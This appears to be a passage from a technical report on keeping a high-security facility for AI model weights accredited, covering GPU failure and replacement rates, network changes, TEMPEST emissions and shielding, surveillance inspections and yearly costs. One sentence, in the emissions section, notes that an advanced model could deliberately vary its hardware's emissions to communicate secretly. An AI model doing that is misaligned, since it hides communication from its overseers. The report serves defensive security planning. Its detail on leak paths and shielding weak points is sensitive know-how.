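Meta's more recent figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators, compared with 17 for Llama 3. GPU faults, including memory faults, account for about 3 of those 10. Meta attributes the improvement to fixing particular faults and aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Isolation helps because a few machines can cause many failures. Investigators traced all 37 interruptions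 from faulty calculations to seven servers.

Failures per accelerator may rise as clusters grow. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for a cluster of that size, and Lablup cites another estimate of about 30 minutes. The figures may also differ because they count different events.

Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, recorded 17 failure events in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. That is about 22 a year per 100 GPUs, but the 17 include problems such as slow performance. The company examined ten GPU failures closely, and the error codes in all ten normally call for a restart, a reset or a reboot. Staff replaced one GPU in November 2025 after its server stopped recognizing it. That GPU had reported no fatal error but had corrected faults in 254 rows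 of its memory.

After a hardware replacement at the same site, nobody renewed the GPU licenses, so the affected servers couldn't rejoin the cluster and attempts to restart training failed for hours. A secure facility could have similar delays if it replaced hardware without updating its list of approved devices.

The gap between errors and replacements is widest at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues counted 63,253 GPU errors there in 855 days, but one GPU produced 99% of the most common kind (*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, 2025). Only six of the 848 GPUs studied had uncorrectable "double-bit" memory errors, and four had failures of the mechanism that works around bad memory. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these GPUs. That would mean replacing 0.3% to 0.5% of the GPUs a year, depending on how many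 had both problems, not counting GPUs replaced for other reasons.

Delta's GPUs were mostly older models, and newer ones aren't necessarily more reliable. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the earlier A100s, perhaps because H100s have more memory.

| Source | Hardware and period | What it counts | Yearly rate per 100 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
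| Meta's Llama 3 report | Up to 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Unexpected interruptions to training | 17 (9 from GPUs and their memory) |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs, a recurring job | Unexpected interruptions to training | About 10 (3 from GPUs and their memory) |
| Lablup | 504 B200s, 55 days | Failure events, including slow machines | About 22 |
| Cui and colleagues | 848 A40s and A100s, 855 days | GPUs with memory faults that probably led to replacement | 0.3 to 0.5 |

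*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting servers, the top of that range is close to Meta's newer rate of about 5.5% a month for hardware faults alone.

These studies allow a rough estimate for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. At Meta's newer rate, it would have about 1,050 interruptions a year. If restarting on the same hardware fixed between 23% and 73% of them, about 280 to 810 would need a reset, repair or replacement, which is roughly one or two a day. Fewer parts than that would leave the room. If every fault in a GPU or its memory led to a replacement, technicians would swap about six accelerators a week. At Delta's rate, they would swap about one. They might also replace about one storage drive a week.

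The example of 24 replacement parts a day assumes a failure every hour, so it applies only to the largest clusters. At Meta's newer rate, a cluster would need about 83,000 accelerators to have an interruption every hour, and many of those interruptions would not involve replacing a part.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which every repaired server must pass a 2- to 2.5-hour stress test of its GPUs, processor and connections before it is used again. A secure facility could check the server's identity and firmware during the same test, so the security check need not add much delay.

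### Cables and optical modules

Published failure rates for network links are low. At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers' network cards and the first switch failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which would be about six a month in a cluster with 10,000 such links. Network faults still cause a noticeable share of interruptions. Alibaba attributed 9.1% of its training failures to network cards and 6.7% to optical parts, according to *SHIFT* (2025), while the comparable figure for all network faults in some Microsoft Azure clusters was 8.3%.

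Better design can reduce hardware swaps. *From ASIC to Fleet*, a paper from Meta (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026), compares the company's own network card with vendors' cards in the same type of general-purpose server. Over ten months, Meta's card needed 2.3 times fewer swaps. It gives each host its own isolated section of the card, so a fault is easier to locate and affects fewer machines.

Clusters can also tolerate broken links for longer than they used to. OpenAI, Microsoft and several chipmakers developed a network protocol called MRC, which spreads each transfer over many paths and avoids any that fail. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) write in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* that failed links between switches can now largely be ignored. Staff still schedule them for repair, but at low priority. Repairing one link can disturb its neighbors, which is another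 reason to save repairs for planned visits.

Faults in the links between a server and its first switch are more disruptive. When one optical module briefly failed during a training job on 50,000 GPUs, four such links dropped out repeatedly and the job ran about 25% slower for a minute. A fault in the module on a server's network card can still stop the job, although Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

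Future switches may need repairs less often, but each repair may involve replacing more hardware. In co-packaged optics, the parts that convert electrical signals to light sit in the same package as the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module. Meta measured about five times as long between link failures with this design, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). But technicians cannot replace the optical part separately, so if it fails, they could have to bring a whole new switch into the room.

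### How long a generation stays

Nvidia used to release its main AI hardware designs roughly every two to three years, with the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, and Blackwell in large numbers by early 2025. It then moved to a yearly schedule, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin planned for the second half of 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027. AMD also plans a new accelerator each year. A new release lets a company buy better hardware, but the company doesn't have to remove its old hardware at the same time. People often say that companies replace AI hardware every two to three years, which roughly matches Nvidia's earlier release schedule.

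Company accounts suggest a longer life. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, so a $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle depreciated servers over as long as six years. Meta had just lengthened its period to five and a half years, while Amazon had cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. Among companies that rent out accelerators, CoreWeave used six years and Nebius four.

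Critics think these depreciation periods are too long and make profits look higher than they are. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that hardware with a product cycle of two to three years should not be depreciated over a longer period. He estimated that the largest technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years because it lasts that long. Burry may be right that old accelerators lose value quickly, and Nvidia has an interest in saying they don't. For accreditation, though, the physical equipment matters more than its value in the accounts, and a GPU worth very little can stay in its rack for years.

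Several companies keep accelerators for a long time. Microsoft retired its cloud machines with V100 GPUs in September 2025, more than seven years after introducing them. Google said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old accelerators were fully in use. The Google trial in *HardwareDx*, published in November 2026, included 225 H100 repairs, so H100s were still fairly common there. These examples are skewed toward hardware that lasted, because companies rarely announce what they scrapped early. Even so, two to three years looks too short as a general estimate of how long accelerators stay in place.

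Operators add hardware more often. Delta gained 320 newer GPUs, while the 848 older ones that Cui and colleagues studied stayed in regular use. A large AI company probably adds a hardware generation every year or two and removes each one after about five to eight years.

The replacement cycle could be shorter in a secure room because its space and power are scarce. An ordinary company can put new accelerators in a new building and leave the old ones running. Suppose a company has only one accredited room, with a fixed power supply, and new accelerators do three times as much work per watt. Replacing the old hardware would triple the room's output, while accrediting another room might take a year or more. The company might then replace its accelerators after two or three years even if they all still worked. There are no public data on how often operators of secure AI clusters replace their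 hardware.

### Changing the network without moving a cable

Software can change how data moves through a cluster many times a minute while every cable stays in place. With MRC, the sending network card typically keeps a list of 128 to 256 paths to each destination, and each packet's address lists the switches it should pass through. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and replaces it with one from its reserve. It keeps testing the abandoned path and starts using it again if enough tests succeed.

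An optical circuit switch can change which racks are directly linked without anyone entering the room. Fibers from many racks stay plugged into the switch. In a common design, tiny mirrors inside it direct the light from each fiber into another. If the mirrors connect rack A to rack B, software can tilt them so that light from rack A goes to rack C instead.

Google has used optical switches in its accelerator clusters for years. Its fourth-generation system connected 4,096 accelerators in 64 racks through 48 of these switches, so operators could connect the racks differently for each job or leave out a broken one. *OMRC* (Ding, Pradeep and Singh, 2026) proposes using such switches to respond to network failures as well. In the paper's test, a link failed for 40 seconds during training, and moving its traffic to working connections gave 5.3% more throughput than MRC alone.

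Moving the switch's mirrors would make a list of directly connected racks out of date, even though a diagram of the cables would still be accurate. If an approved design keeps two groups of machines apart, a command to the switch could connect them without any visible change in the room. To stay accredited, the company would need to control such commands as carefully as it controls the cables.

### How often people move cables

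No operator seems to have published how often it physically recables a large cluster. Indirect evidence suggests that most cabling work happens when the cluster is first built. Installers may have to connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables in a few months, and *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that a "non-negligible portion" of them malfunction, for instance because construction dust gets into the connectors.

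The main layout seems to change little after installation. In the clusters described by Araujo and colleagues, staff set each switch's forwarding table when they install the switch and generally never change it. Packet addresses also follow the network's physical arrangement, so moving many cables would mean revising the configuration too. This design would be impractical if staff recabled the network often. Small research clusters, which don't publish such accounts, may still be recabled often.

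Expansion is the main exception. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs has to span several buildings, and Meta's network lets the company add buildings over time, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Each new building needs fibers that cross a secure perimeter to reach the existing ones. A company that expects to expand could install spare fibers at the start and leave them capped until they are needed.

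### What new racks demand from the building

The power each rack needs has risen quickly. A rack with four air-cooled H100 servers draws about 40 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 accelerators, draws about 120, and in 2025 Nvidia announced racks of up to 600 kilowatts for 2027.

Denser racks do not necessarily require new openings in the walls. A room with 6 megawatts for its computers could hold 50 racks of 120 kilowatts or 10 racks of 600 kilowatts, and both layouts would use the same power and give off the same heat. The company would have to rebuild the power and cooling connections inside the room to switch to the denser racks, but it might not have to change the perimeter. New openings become much more likely if it fills all 50 positions with the denser racks, because the room would then need 30 megawatts.

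Changing from air to liquid cooling is the most likely reason to cut through a wall, since an air-cooled room may have no suitable pipes. If water warms by 10°C in the cooling system, removing 6 megawatts of heat takes about 143 liters per second. At a flow of two meters per second, that requires supply and return pipes each about 30 centimeters wide. Twice the heat would require pipes about 43 centimeters wide, or a second pair. Once a room has large enough pipes, later generations of liquid-cooled hardware can use them.

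**Power.** Electrical current equals power divided by voltage. At about 50 volts, which today's racks use internally, a 600-kilowatt rack would need 12,000 amperes and a very large amount of copper. At 800 volts, it would need 750 amperes. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) includes an 800-volt direct-current roadmap among NVIDIA's plans.

The higher voltage doesn't by itself require a new opening either. ASHRAE's *Resilient Design*, guidance from an engineering society for building systems, explains that existing data centers can keep their alternating-current supply and convert it to direct current in "side car" racks next to the computers. A new building can instead distribute direct current from central equipment. If that equipment is outside the secure room, new cables have to come through the wall, but they might fit in the old openings. ASHRAE expects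 later designs to reach 1,500 volts and recommends choosing equipment now that the owner can reuse at that voltage.

**Weight.** A GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and stands on roughly 0.7 square meters, so the floor beneath it carries about two tonnes per square meter. Many raised floors cannot support that. A company could often strengthen the floor from inside the room. But if another tenant is below, the floor is also part of the secure perimeter, and new supports might have to pass through it.

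A company could avoid much of this work by building for the next generation of hardware at the start, with oversized pipes, a strong floor and sealed openings for future power cables. It would have to guess at designs that don't exist yet, but installing a pipe that goes unused costs much less than closing an accredited room to cut through a wall.

| Change | Likely frequency | Quality of the evidence |
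|---|---|---|
| Machine needs a reset, repair or replacement | About 3 to 8 times a year per 100 accelerators | Fair: good counts of interruptions, but restart rates from other clusters |
| Accelerator replaced | About 0.3 to 3 a year per 100, or up to 9 on the Llama 3 figures | Weak: most studies count errors or interruptions |
| Link between a server and its first switch fails | About 0.7 a year per 100 links | Fair: one operator's rate, reported secondhand |
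| New generation added | Every one to two years | Good for release dates, weaker for purchases |
| Old generation removed | After about five to eight years, possibly sooner in a secure room | Fair for commercial sites, none for secure AI clusters |
| Traffic rerouted in software | Continuously | Good: engineers' accounts of production clusters |
| Layout changed by an optical circuit switch | For a new job or after a failure | Fair on how it works, no published rate |
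| Cables moved to a new layout | Rarely after installation, except for expansion | Poor: indirect evidence only |
| New opening in the perimeter | When a room first needs liquid cooling or much more total power | Weak: inferred from rack designs |

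## Whether new equipment calls for new emissions and surveillance tests

New accelerators can give off different signals from the machines they replace, even if the room itself doesn't change. The officials responsible for the room may then want an emissions test, which measures what the company's own equipment leaks by accident. They may also want a surveillance inspection, a search for planted devices.

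### How equipment leaks information

Computers switch electric currents, and every changing current creates an electromagnetic field. If the changes depend on the data, the field carries traces of it. Some of these traces travel through the air as radio waves. Others leave through the power lines, because a chip draws more current when it works harder. A signal in one cable can also produce a faint copy in a neighboring cable or metal pipe that leads out of the room. To limit this, engineers keep "red" lines, which carry unencrypted classified data, away from "black" lines, which carry encrypted or unclassified data.

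A new accelerator may switch at different frequencies or draw larger currents than the old one, and a new power supply may let more of the chip's activity reach the building's wiring. A rerouted copper cable may end up beside a black line or a coolant pipe. Optical fiber is safer because light in a fiber creates no electromagnetic field that nearby metal could pick up, although the electronics at each end still do. The filter questions on ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* apply to copper and coaxial lines, so applicants whose outgoing signal lines are fiber can skip them.

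At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak through emissions, but a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about a quarter of a second. Thiergart and colleagues add a danger specific to AI, which is that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly.

### Public and restricted rules

STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) reproduces a Defense Department security check dated June 2026. TEMPEST considerations apply to every site outside the continental United States but only to selected sites within it. Where they apply, the inspector must verify that a certified TEMPEST technical authority made the assessment. The check cites a national policy and an instruction on countermeasures for facilities, both from 2004.

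That instruction, CNSSI 7000, is not public, so outsiders can't look up which equipment changes call for a new assessment. Details of individual facilities can be sensitive too. In its guide for builders of small shielded rooms, NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, warns designers that naming a project's location alongside its shielding requirements could raise a document's classification (*TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure*, 2026).

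The public forms do show what the specialist considers. The TEMPEST checklist covers the distance to the site's boundaries, the occupants of other floors and any foreign-controlled areas within 100 meters. It also covers the power source and the amount of information processed at each classification level. A hardware refresh could therefore change answers on the form besides the equipment list.

### Testing each model of equipment

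One way to control emissions is to buy equipment that leaks very little. The National Security Agency's archived page *TEMPEST Certification Program* describes three related programs, which cover certified products, test services and "zoned" equipment. A laboratory measures a product's emissions, and the agency certifies the product if they are low enough.

NSA limits each certification to a specific product, manufacturer and configuration. An identical replacement should therefore not need a new test, but a new accelerator would. A tray with a different power supply might also need one, even if its accelerators were the same. Because a new generation of accelerators comes out every year, a company that relied on certified equipment could be waiting for laboratories to finish testing while its competitors installed the latest hardware.

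Thiergart and colleagues cite the standard TEMPEST/1-92 as the basis for Red Zone countermeasures. This is a little odd because its title describes laboratory tests for emissions, not the construction of rooms. Public copies also have large gaps, and a private company would probably need government help to apply the standard properly.

### Keeping equipment far from uncontrolled space

Signals weaken with distance, so ordinary equipment may be acceptable if nobody hostile can get close. The specialist considers the "inspectable space", the area around the equipment where the owner could find and remove an eavesdropper or where eavesdropping would be impractical. In the usual scheme, zone A has less than 20 meters of this space and zone B has 20 to 100 meters. Walls that weaken signals can make up for a shorter distance.

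Far from a transmitter, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, so moving the boundary from 20 meters to 100 reduces the power received there 25-fold. A good metal enclosure reduces it far more.

An identical tray shouldn't affect a finding based on distance. A new generation of hardware might, because the specialist judged the old machines at that distance. The finding can also become outdated even if the hardware stays the same, such as when a foreign company rents the floor above. A remote site whose owner controls the surrounding land would be much easier to manage than a few floors in a city.

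Thiergart and colleagues do not specify which zone a Red Zone should belong to. The answer affects the cost of future refreshes, because a site with plenty of controlled space might not need such strong shielding.

### Shielding the room

A metal enclosure weakens the emissions from any equipment inside it, so the specialist doesn't need to know as much about each machine. A company can change the equipment without reopening the specialist's finding on shielding as long as it doesn't alter the enclosure and the new machines stay within the limits the specialist assumed. Machines that produce much stronger emissions, or draw more power than the filters can carry, would still require a review.

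But the shielding in an ordinary SCIF may be limited. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an In Compliance article by an employee of the shielding manufacturer ETS-Lindgren, describes the barrier in the SCIF specifications as foil between two layers of drywall. The foil extends only 6 to 8 inches along the floor and ceiling, and the screws for the second layer of drywall pierce it. Most pipes and cables pass through untreated. The author has an interest in selling stronger rooms, but his description fits the earlier evidence that many SCIFs aren't Faraday cages.

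The stronger standard is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, which the agency released after a freedom of information request. To meet it, a room needs metal on all six sides, special doors, filters and treated openings. According to In Compliance, the SCIF specifications don't refer to this standard, though builders often confuse the two. The SL5 draft applies SCIF rules to the room and NSA 94-106 to the racks inside it.

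### What 100 decibels means

For systems that process protected models, Thiergart and colleagues want racks with 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, "or equivalent". Decibels describe a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

power ratio = 10^(decibels ÷ 10).

Attenuation of 100 decibels reduces power by a factor of ten billion, so one watt inside the rack would become a tenth of a billionth of a watt outside. At 60 decibels the factor is a million, which lets through 10,000 times as much power.

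NSA 94-106 sets a flat figure of 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz for the isolation of power lines. A separate chart sets the limits for the enclosure, which are probably lower for slowly changing magnetic fields because thin metal blocks them poorly. NAVFAC's guide to stronger, welded rooms, *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), and the data sheet for a commercial shielded rack, ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026), both allow lower figures for these fields.

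| Specification or product | Magnetic fields | Electric fields | Radio waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | 100 dB from 1 kHz | 100 dB from 1 kHz | 100 dB up to 10 GHz |
| NAVFAC, welded room (default) | 60 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kHz | 100 dB from 1 kHz | 100 dB up to 10 GHz |
| NAVFAC, demountable room (default) | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz | 60 dB from 1 kHz | 60 dB up to 18 GHz |
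| ETS-Lindgren rack | 10 dB at 1 kHz, 60 dB at 1 MHz | 25 dB at 1 kHz, 100 dB from 1 MHz | 90 dB |

At 1 kHz, the commercial rack lets through a tenth of the magnetic power, a billion times more than the SL5 draft would allow on a literal reading. Its power supply provides 3.6 kilowatts (120 volts at 30 amperes), while a current rack of 72 accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts. A company could not house its AI hardware in this product and would need a custom enclosure with much larger power filters and openings for liquid cooling.

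### Doors, pipes and cables

A shielded enclosure is only about as effective as its worst opening. If the walls let through one ten-billionth of the power but a badly closed door lets through one millionth, the enclosure provides about 60 decibels of shielding.

Springy metal fingers seal the gap between a shielded door and its frame. Dirt, corrosion or a bent finger can break the seal, so the fingers need regular cleaning and inspection. NAVFAC requires a test of 5,000 openings and closings, and wants builders to supply two spares for every gasket and enough door-repair supplies for two years.

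The door of a busy room, opened 100 times a day, would reach 5,000 openings in about seven weeks. But at the failure rates estimated earlier, technicians would open a rack of 72 accelerators for repairs only about two to six times a year, so careless closing is a greater danger to a rack than wear.

While the rack is open, its shielding hardly works. The company could stop all protected work in the rack during the repair, or rely on the room's shielding. The second option keeps the other trays running but is much less attractive if the room has only the foil barrier of an ordinary SCIF.

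**Cooling pipes.** A narrow metal tube blocks radio waves too long to fit through it, so builders can pass air or liquid through a shield without letting them through. An air-filled round tube must be narrower than about 1.8 centimeters to block waves at 10 GHz. A bare opening 30 centimeters wide would let through waves above roughly 600 MHz. Large pipes may therefore need an insert that divides the flow among many small tubes, which makes the pumps work harder. Coolant changes how the waves travel, so the designer can't rely on the figures for air.

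NAVFAC requires these tubes to be at least five times as long as they are wide. The piping must be metal with electrically continuous joints, and workers must fit metal covers when they open an oversized pipe for maintenance. But just outside the shield, each pipe needs a nonconductive section at least 15 centimeters long so the metal doesn't carry signals away. Replacing that section with steel could weaken the protection, even if the enclosure itself isn't touched.

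A copper power or data cable that passes through the shield can carry signals out like an antenna, so every conductor needs a filter. A 120-kilowatt rack on a three-phase, 480-volt supply draws about 145 amperes per conductor. A filter sized for an older rack may be too small for that current, and replacing it means opening the shield.

Filters that block fast signals would also block fast data, so the copper links between accelerators have to stay within one enclosure, which suits current racks. Links between racks can use fiber, which passes through a narrow tube as long as the cable contains no metal. If a future design used copper to join accelerators in two racks, the company might have to put both racks in one larger enclosure.

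### How inspectors measure shielding

Testers place a transmitter on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other, and compare the signal with what they would receive without the shield. NSA prefers the transmitter inside because the test is meant to measure what escapes. The standard test covers 13 combinations of field type and frequency. Testers check at least four places, as well as doors, ducts, filters and joints. The lowest result counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure.

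A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would fill about 140 racks of 72 each. If testers took all 13 readings at four places on each rack, they would need about 7,300 readings, plus more for the doors and pipes. Some of the antennas might not fit inside a rack full of trays. When an enclosure does not need on-site assembly, NSA allows the contractor to test a similar sample at the factory. A company could test a sample of its rack design in the same way, then check each installed rack for damage and leaks.

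For that check, NAVFAC describes a "sniffer" that detects leaks along the seams. Workers mark and repair any point where the reading jumps by more than 10 decibels, then test it again. They run the final test once all the pipes and cables are in place. For welded rooms, NAVFAC requires the shielding to work with current in the filters, the ventilation running and the doors in their normal position, which can expose problems that a test of an empty room would miss.

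Neither the NSA specification nor the SL5 draft sets an interval for retesting. NSA requires an enclosure to keep its attenuation for at least five years without major repairs, provided the owner follows the maintenance instructions. That requirement applies to the builder, and treating it as permission to skip tests for five years would be unwise. A reasonable routine would be to inspect the seal after every repair, check the seams each year, and repeat the full test after any new opening or filter, though the TEMPEST specialist could require more.

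### Whether racks need the full specification

The SL5 Task Force leaves open whether racks must meet all of NSA 94-106 or a reduced version. The argument for the full version is that a state with years to prepare might detect signals that an ordinary laboratory would miss, and that a company can't easily add shielding to thousands of racks after learning that it installed too little. Adamo Security says that modern equipment in SCIFs leaks less than Cold War equipment did, but that sensors have become far more sensitive.

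The room and distance add to the attenuation that a rack's shield provides. If a rack provided 60 decibels and a properly shielded room another 40, the total would be roughly 100. NAVFAC warns that designers who fail to consult a TEMPEST specialist may install expensive, unnecessary countermeasures or leave out necessary ones.

Relaxing the requirement for low-frequency magnetic fields seems easiest to justify, because they fade quickly with distance, can carry little data and are the hardest to block with a rack-sized metal box. A company would still have to protect its cryptographic keys, since even a slow leak could reveal one. There is less reason to relax the requirement at higher frequencies, where leaks can carry more data and commercial products already provide 90 to 100 decibels of shielding.

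### Surveillance inspections

A surveillance inspection is broader than checking a tray for tampering before installation, because the team also examines the walls, furniture, wiring and anything else that could hide a device.

The accrediting official can order a surveillance countermeasures inspection for a new SCIF or after a "significant" renovation. ODNI doesn't define the term, but cutting through a wall for coolant pipes would probably qualify, because construction workers would have had access to places that are hard to see afterward. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center added language on these inspections to version 1.5 of its specifications.

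Neither a tray swap nor an ordinary hardware refresh is a renovation. But a refresh can bring dozens of outside technicians into the room for weeks, and an official might reasonably want the room searched for surveillance devices when they leave. The company could make this less likely by keeping good escort records and inspecting the hardware before it arrives.

In SCIFs, this work appears to be open only to teams that the government runs or sponsors. This makes sense because a good team needs to know what devices foreign intelligence services use, and much of that knowledge is classified. If the team finds a device, the government may want to investigate before the device's owner learns of the discovery. A dishonest inspector would also have a good opportunity to plant a device.

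A private company guarding only its own weights would have no accrediting official to request a government team and might not be able to get one. It could hire a commercial firm, but that firm would probably know less about the newest surveillance equipment used by the states SL5 is meant to stop. The firm's staff would also need escorts in the Red Zone. A company that already ran models for an intelligence agency could ask the agency for help, though it might agree to search only the rooms holding its own data. Shielding is easier to arrange privately because independent laboratories already test it.

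### Which changes need new tests

| Change | Emissions review | Shielding test | Surveillance inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with an identical part | No | Inspect the seal after closing the rack; test if damaged | No |
| Recabling | Possibly, if copper moves near a line or pipe that leaves the room | Yes, if a cable needs a new opening in the shield | Unlikely without construction |
| Hardware refresh | Probably | Yes, if the racks, filters or pipes change | Unlikely, but the official could ask for one |
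| Building change | Yes, if it affects the perimeter, power or pipes | Yes, if it affects the shield | Plausible after a significant renovation |

These judgments are based on the public rules, and the specialist may have restricted guidance that leads to a different answer. Individual agencies can also be stricter. According to Adamo Security, a Navy message of July 2023 requires approved shielding in all future Navy SCIFs and in existing ones that undergo renovation. A company doing Navy work could therefore have to shield a room because it enlarged a pipe.

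Before a hardware refresh, the company could ask the specialist to set limits on emissions, power and cable routes. It would then measure one rack of each new generation and seek a fuller review only if that rack exceeded the limits. The public rules don't guarantee that a specialist would agree, but shielded racks would make the request easier to grant because the decision would depend less on which accelerators were inside.

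## What it costs each year to keep the accreditation

Accreditation adds two kinds of yearly costs to running an AI cluster. The company pays guards, security officers and alarm technicians even if nobody touches the hardware all year. Whenever the hardware changes, it also pays for escorts, inspections, destroyed parts and idle accelerators. By a rough estimate that excludes construction, these costs would add 2% to 35% to what the company spends on accelerators and their electricity for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The percentage depends mostly on how much new hardware the company inspects and whether the old hardware can leave the building.

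### What the published figures cover

The federal government as a whole spent $18.39 billion on protecting classified information in fiscal year 2017, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. That included $2.63 billion for physical security and $237.81 million for surveillance countermeasures and operations security combined. Contractors spent another $1.49 billion.

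The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement B_ISOO Cost Collection* describes the two-question survey behind the contractors' total. Security officers report how much their facility spends on security labor and what share of its total security budget that represents. Officials then scale up the answers to cover 3,888 facilities approved to store classified material. The $1.49 billion total works out to an average of about $383,000 per facility.

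That average is of little use for estimating the cost for an AI cluster. Of the 3,888 facilities, 3,375 were in the smallest of five classes and only 21 were in the largest, and the count included facilities other than SCIFs. The Department of Defense does not release costs by facility or by class.

Even the totals are unreliable. The office that published the 2017 figures warned that nobody could audit them, and its figures for the 2020s are no better. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) could not establish whether these swings came from changes in spending or in accounting methods.

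ClearanceJobs reports that one published line item naming SCIFs came to $20.42 million in 2016, but it also covered classified copiers and emergency operations centers, so it doesn't measure the cost of SCIF upkeep alone. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* describes a Senate intelligence bill that would require the Director of National Intelligence to estimate the cost of making every intelligence SCIF comply with Directive 705. That estimate would cover compliance, not yearly upkeep.

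### Costs that don't depend on hardware changes

Guards and security officers are probably the largest fixed costs. A cluster that runs overnight would need a SCIF approved for open storage. In the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires guards at such a SCIF to respond to an alarm within five minutes, or within 15 if the site has enough other layers of protection, such as fences and patrols. A company in a city might rely on a nearby response force, but a remote site, which is better for controlling emissions, would probably need its own guards day and night.

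A cleared person must also arrive within 60 minutes, or within another time the accrediting official approves, to search the room and reset the alarm before the guards leave. If the alarm system breaks, a technician must start work within four hours. Cleared staff must occupy the room around the clock until the repair is finished, unless the official has approved another procedure. Round-the-clock staffing is expensive for an office that closes at night but costs almost nothing extra in a cluster that already has a night shift.

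The alarms need testing twice a year. Testers walk through the room four steps at a time, and the motion sensors must respond in at least three of every four trials. Besides the yearly self-inspection, the security officer has to run a yearly emergency drill, update the emergency plan and keep records of visitors and alarms for two years.

Vetting is the only fixed cost with a published price list. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) charges other agencies $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for top-secret clearances. DCSA (2025) announced this rate a year before it took effect on October 1, 2026. A reinvestigation costs $3,230. Continuous vetting, which checks records automatically, costs civilian agencies $83.40 per person a year.

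Waiting for a clearance can cost more than the investigation. Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* reports that top-secret investigations took 57 days on average in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, down from 163 days three quarters earlier. If a new technician costs $150 an hour and has no other work during the wait, 57 days costs about $49,000 and 163 days about $140,000. Most companies could reduce this cost by giving the technician unclassified work.

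The next table estimates the fixed costs of a site with 100,000 accelerators in 1,389 racks. The vetting prices are DCSA's, the 13-month interval comes from the SL5 draft, and everything else is an assumption. DCSA's customers are agencies, so a company guarding only its own weights would have to pay someone else for similar checks.

| Fixed cost | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Two on duty at all times, at $75 an hour each | $1.3 million |
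| Security officers | Five people working 1,800 hours each, at $150 an hour | $1.4 million |
| Alarm upkeep and tests | Lump sum | $0.2 million |
| Shielding checks | Four hours per rack, at $150 an hour | $0.8 million |
| Staff vetting | 200 people rechecked every 13 months at $3,230, plus 40 new hires at $5,890 | $0.8 million |
| Total | | $4.5 million |

This comes to $45 per accelerator. A small cluster would cost much more per accelerator, because two guards cost the same however many racks they protect. With 1,000 accelerators, the guards alone would cost about $1,300 per accelerator each year.

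### A formula for the cost of changes

The costs that grow with hardware changes can be estimated with a simple formula:

yearly change cost = N·f·(h·w + d·g·v) + (N/T)·s·c

The first part covers repairs. There are N·f repairs a year, and each one adds extra labor (h·w) and idle time (d·g·v) to the cost. The second part covers hardware refreshes. N/T accelerators arrive each year, and the company inspects a share s of them at a cost of c each.

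| Symbol | Meaning | First assumption | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Accelerators in the cluster | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| f | Share repaired each year | 9% | 3% |
| h | Extra labor hours per repair | 4 | 4 (still assumed) |
| w | Cost of an hour of labor | $150 | $150 (still assumed) |
| d | Extra idle hours per repair | 24 | 24 (still assumed) |
| g | Accelerators idled by each repair | 1 or 72 | 1 or 72 |
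| v | Value of one accelerator-hour | $3 | $9.52 |
| T | Years between refreshes | 2.5 | 5 |
| s | Share of new accelerators inspected | 1% or 100% | 1% or 100% |
| c | Cost of one inspection | $10,000 | $10,000 (still assumed) |

Under the first set of assumptions, technicians make 9,000 repairs a year. If each repair requires four extra hours of staff time, for example two escorts for two hours each, the added cost is $600 per repair, or $5.4 million a year.

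The revised values for f and T come from the failure and replacement figures in the earlier section on hardware changes. Three percent is the top of the likely range for the share of accelerators replaced, and five years is the short end of the usual service life.

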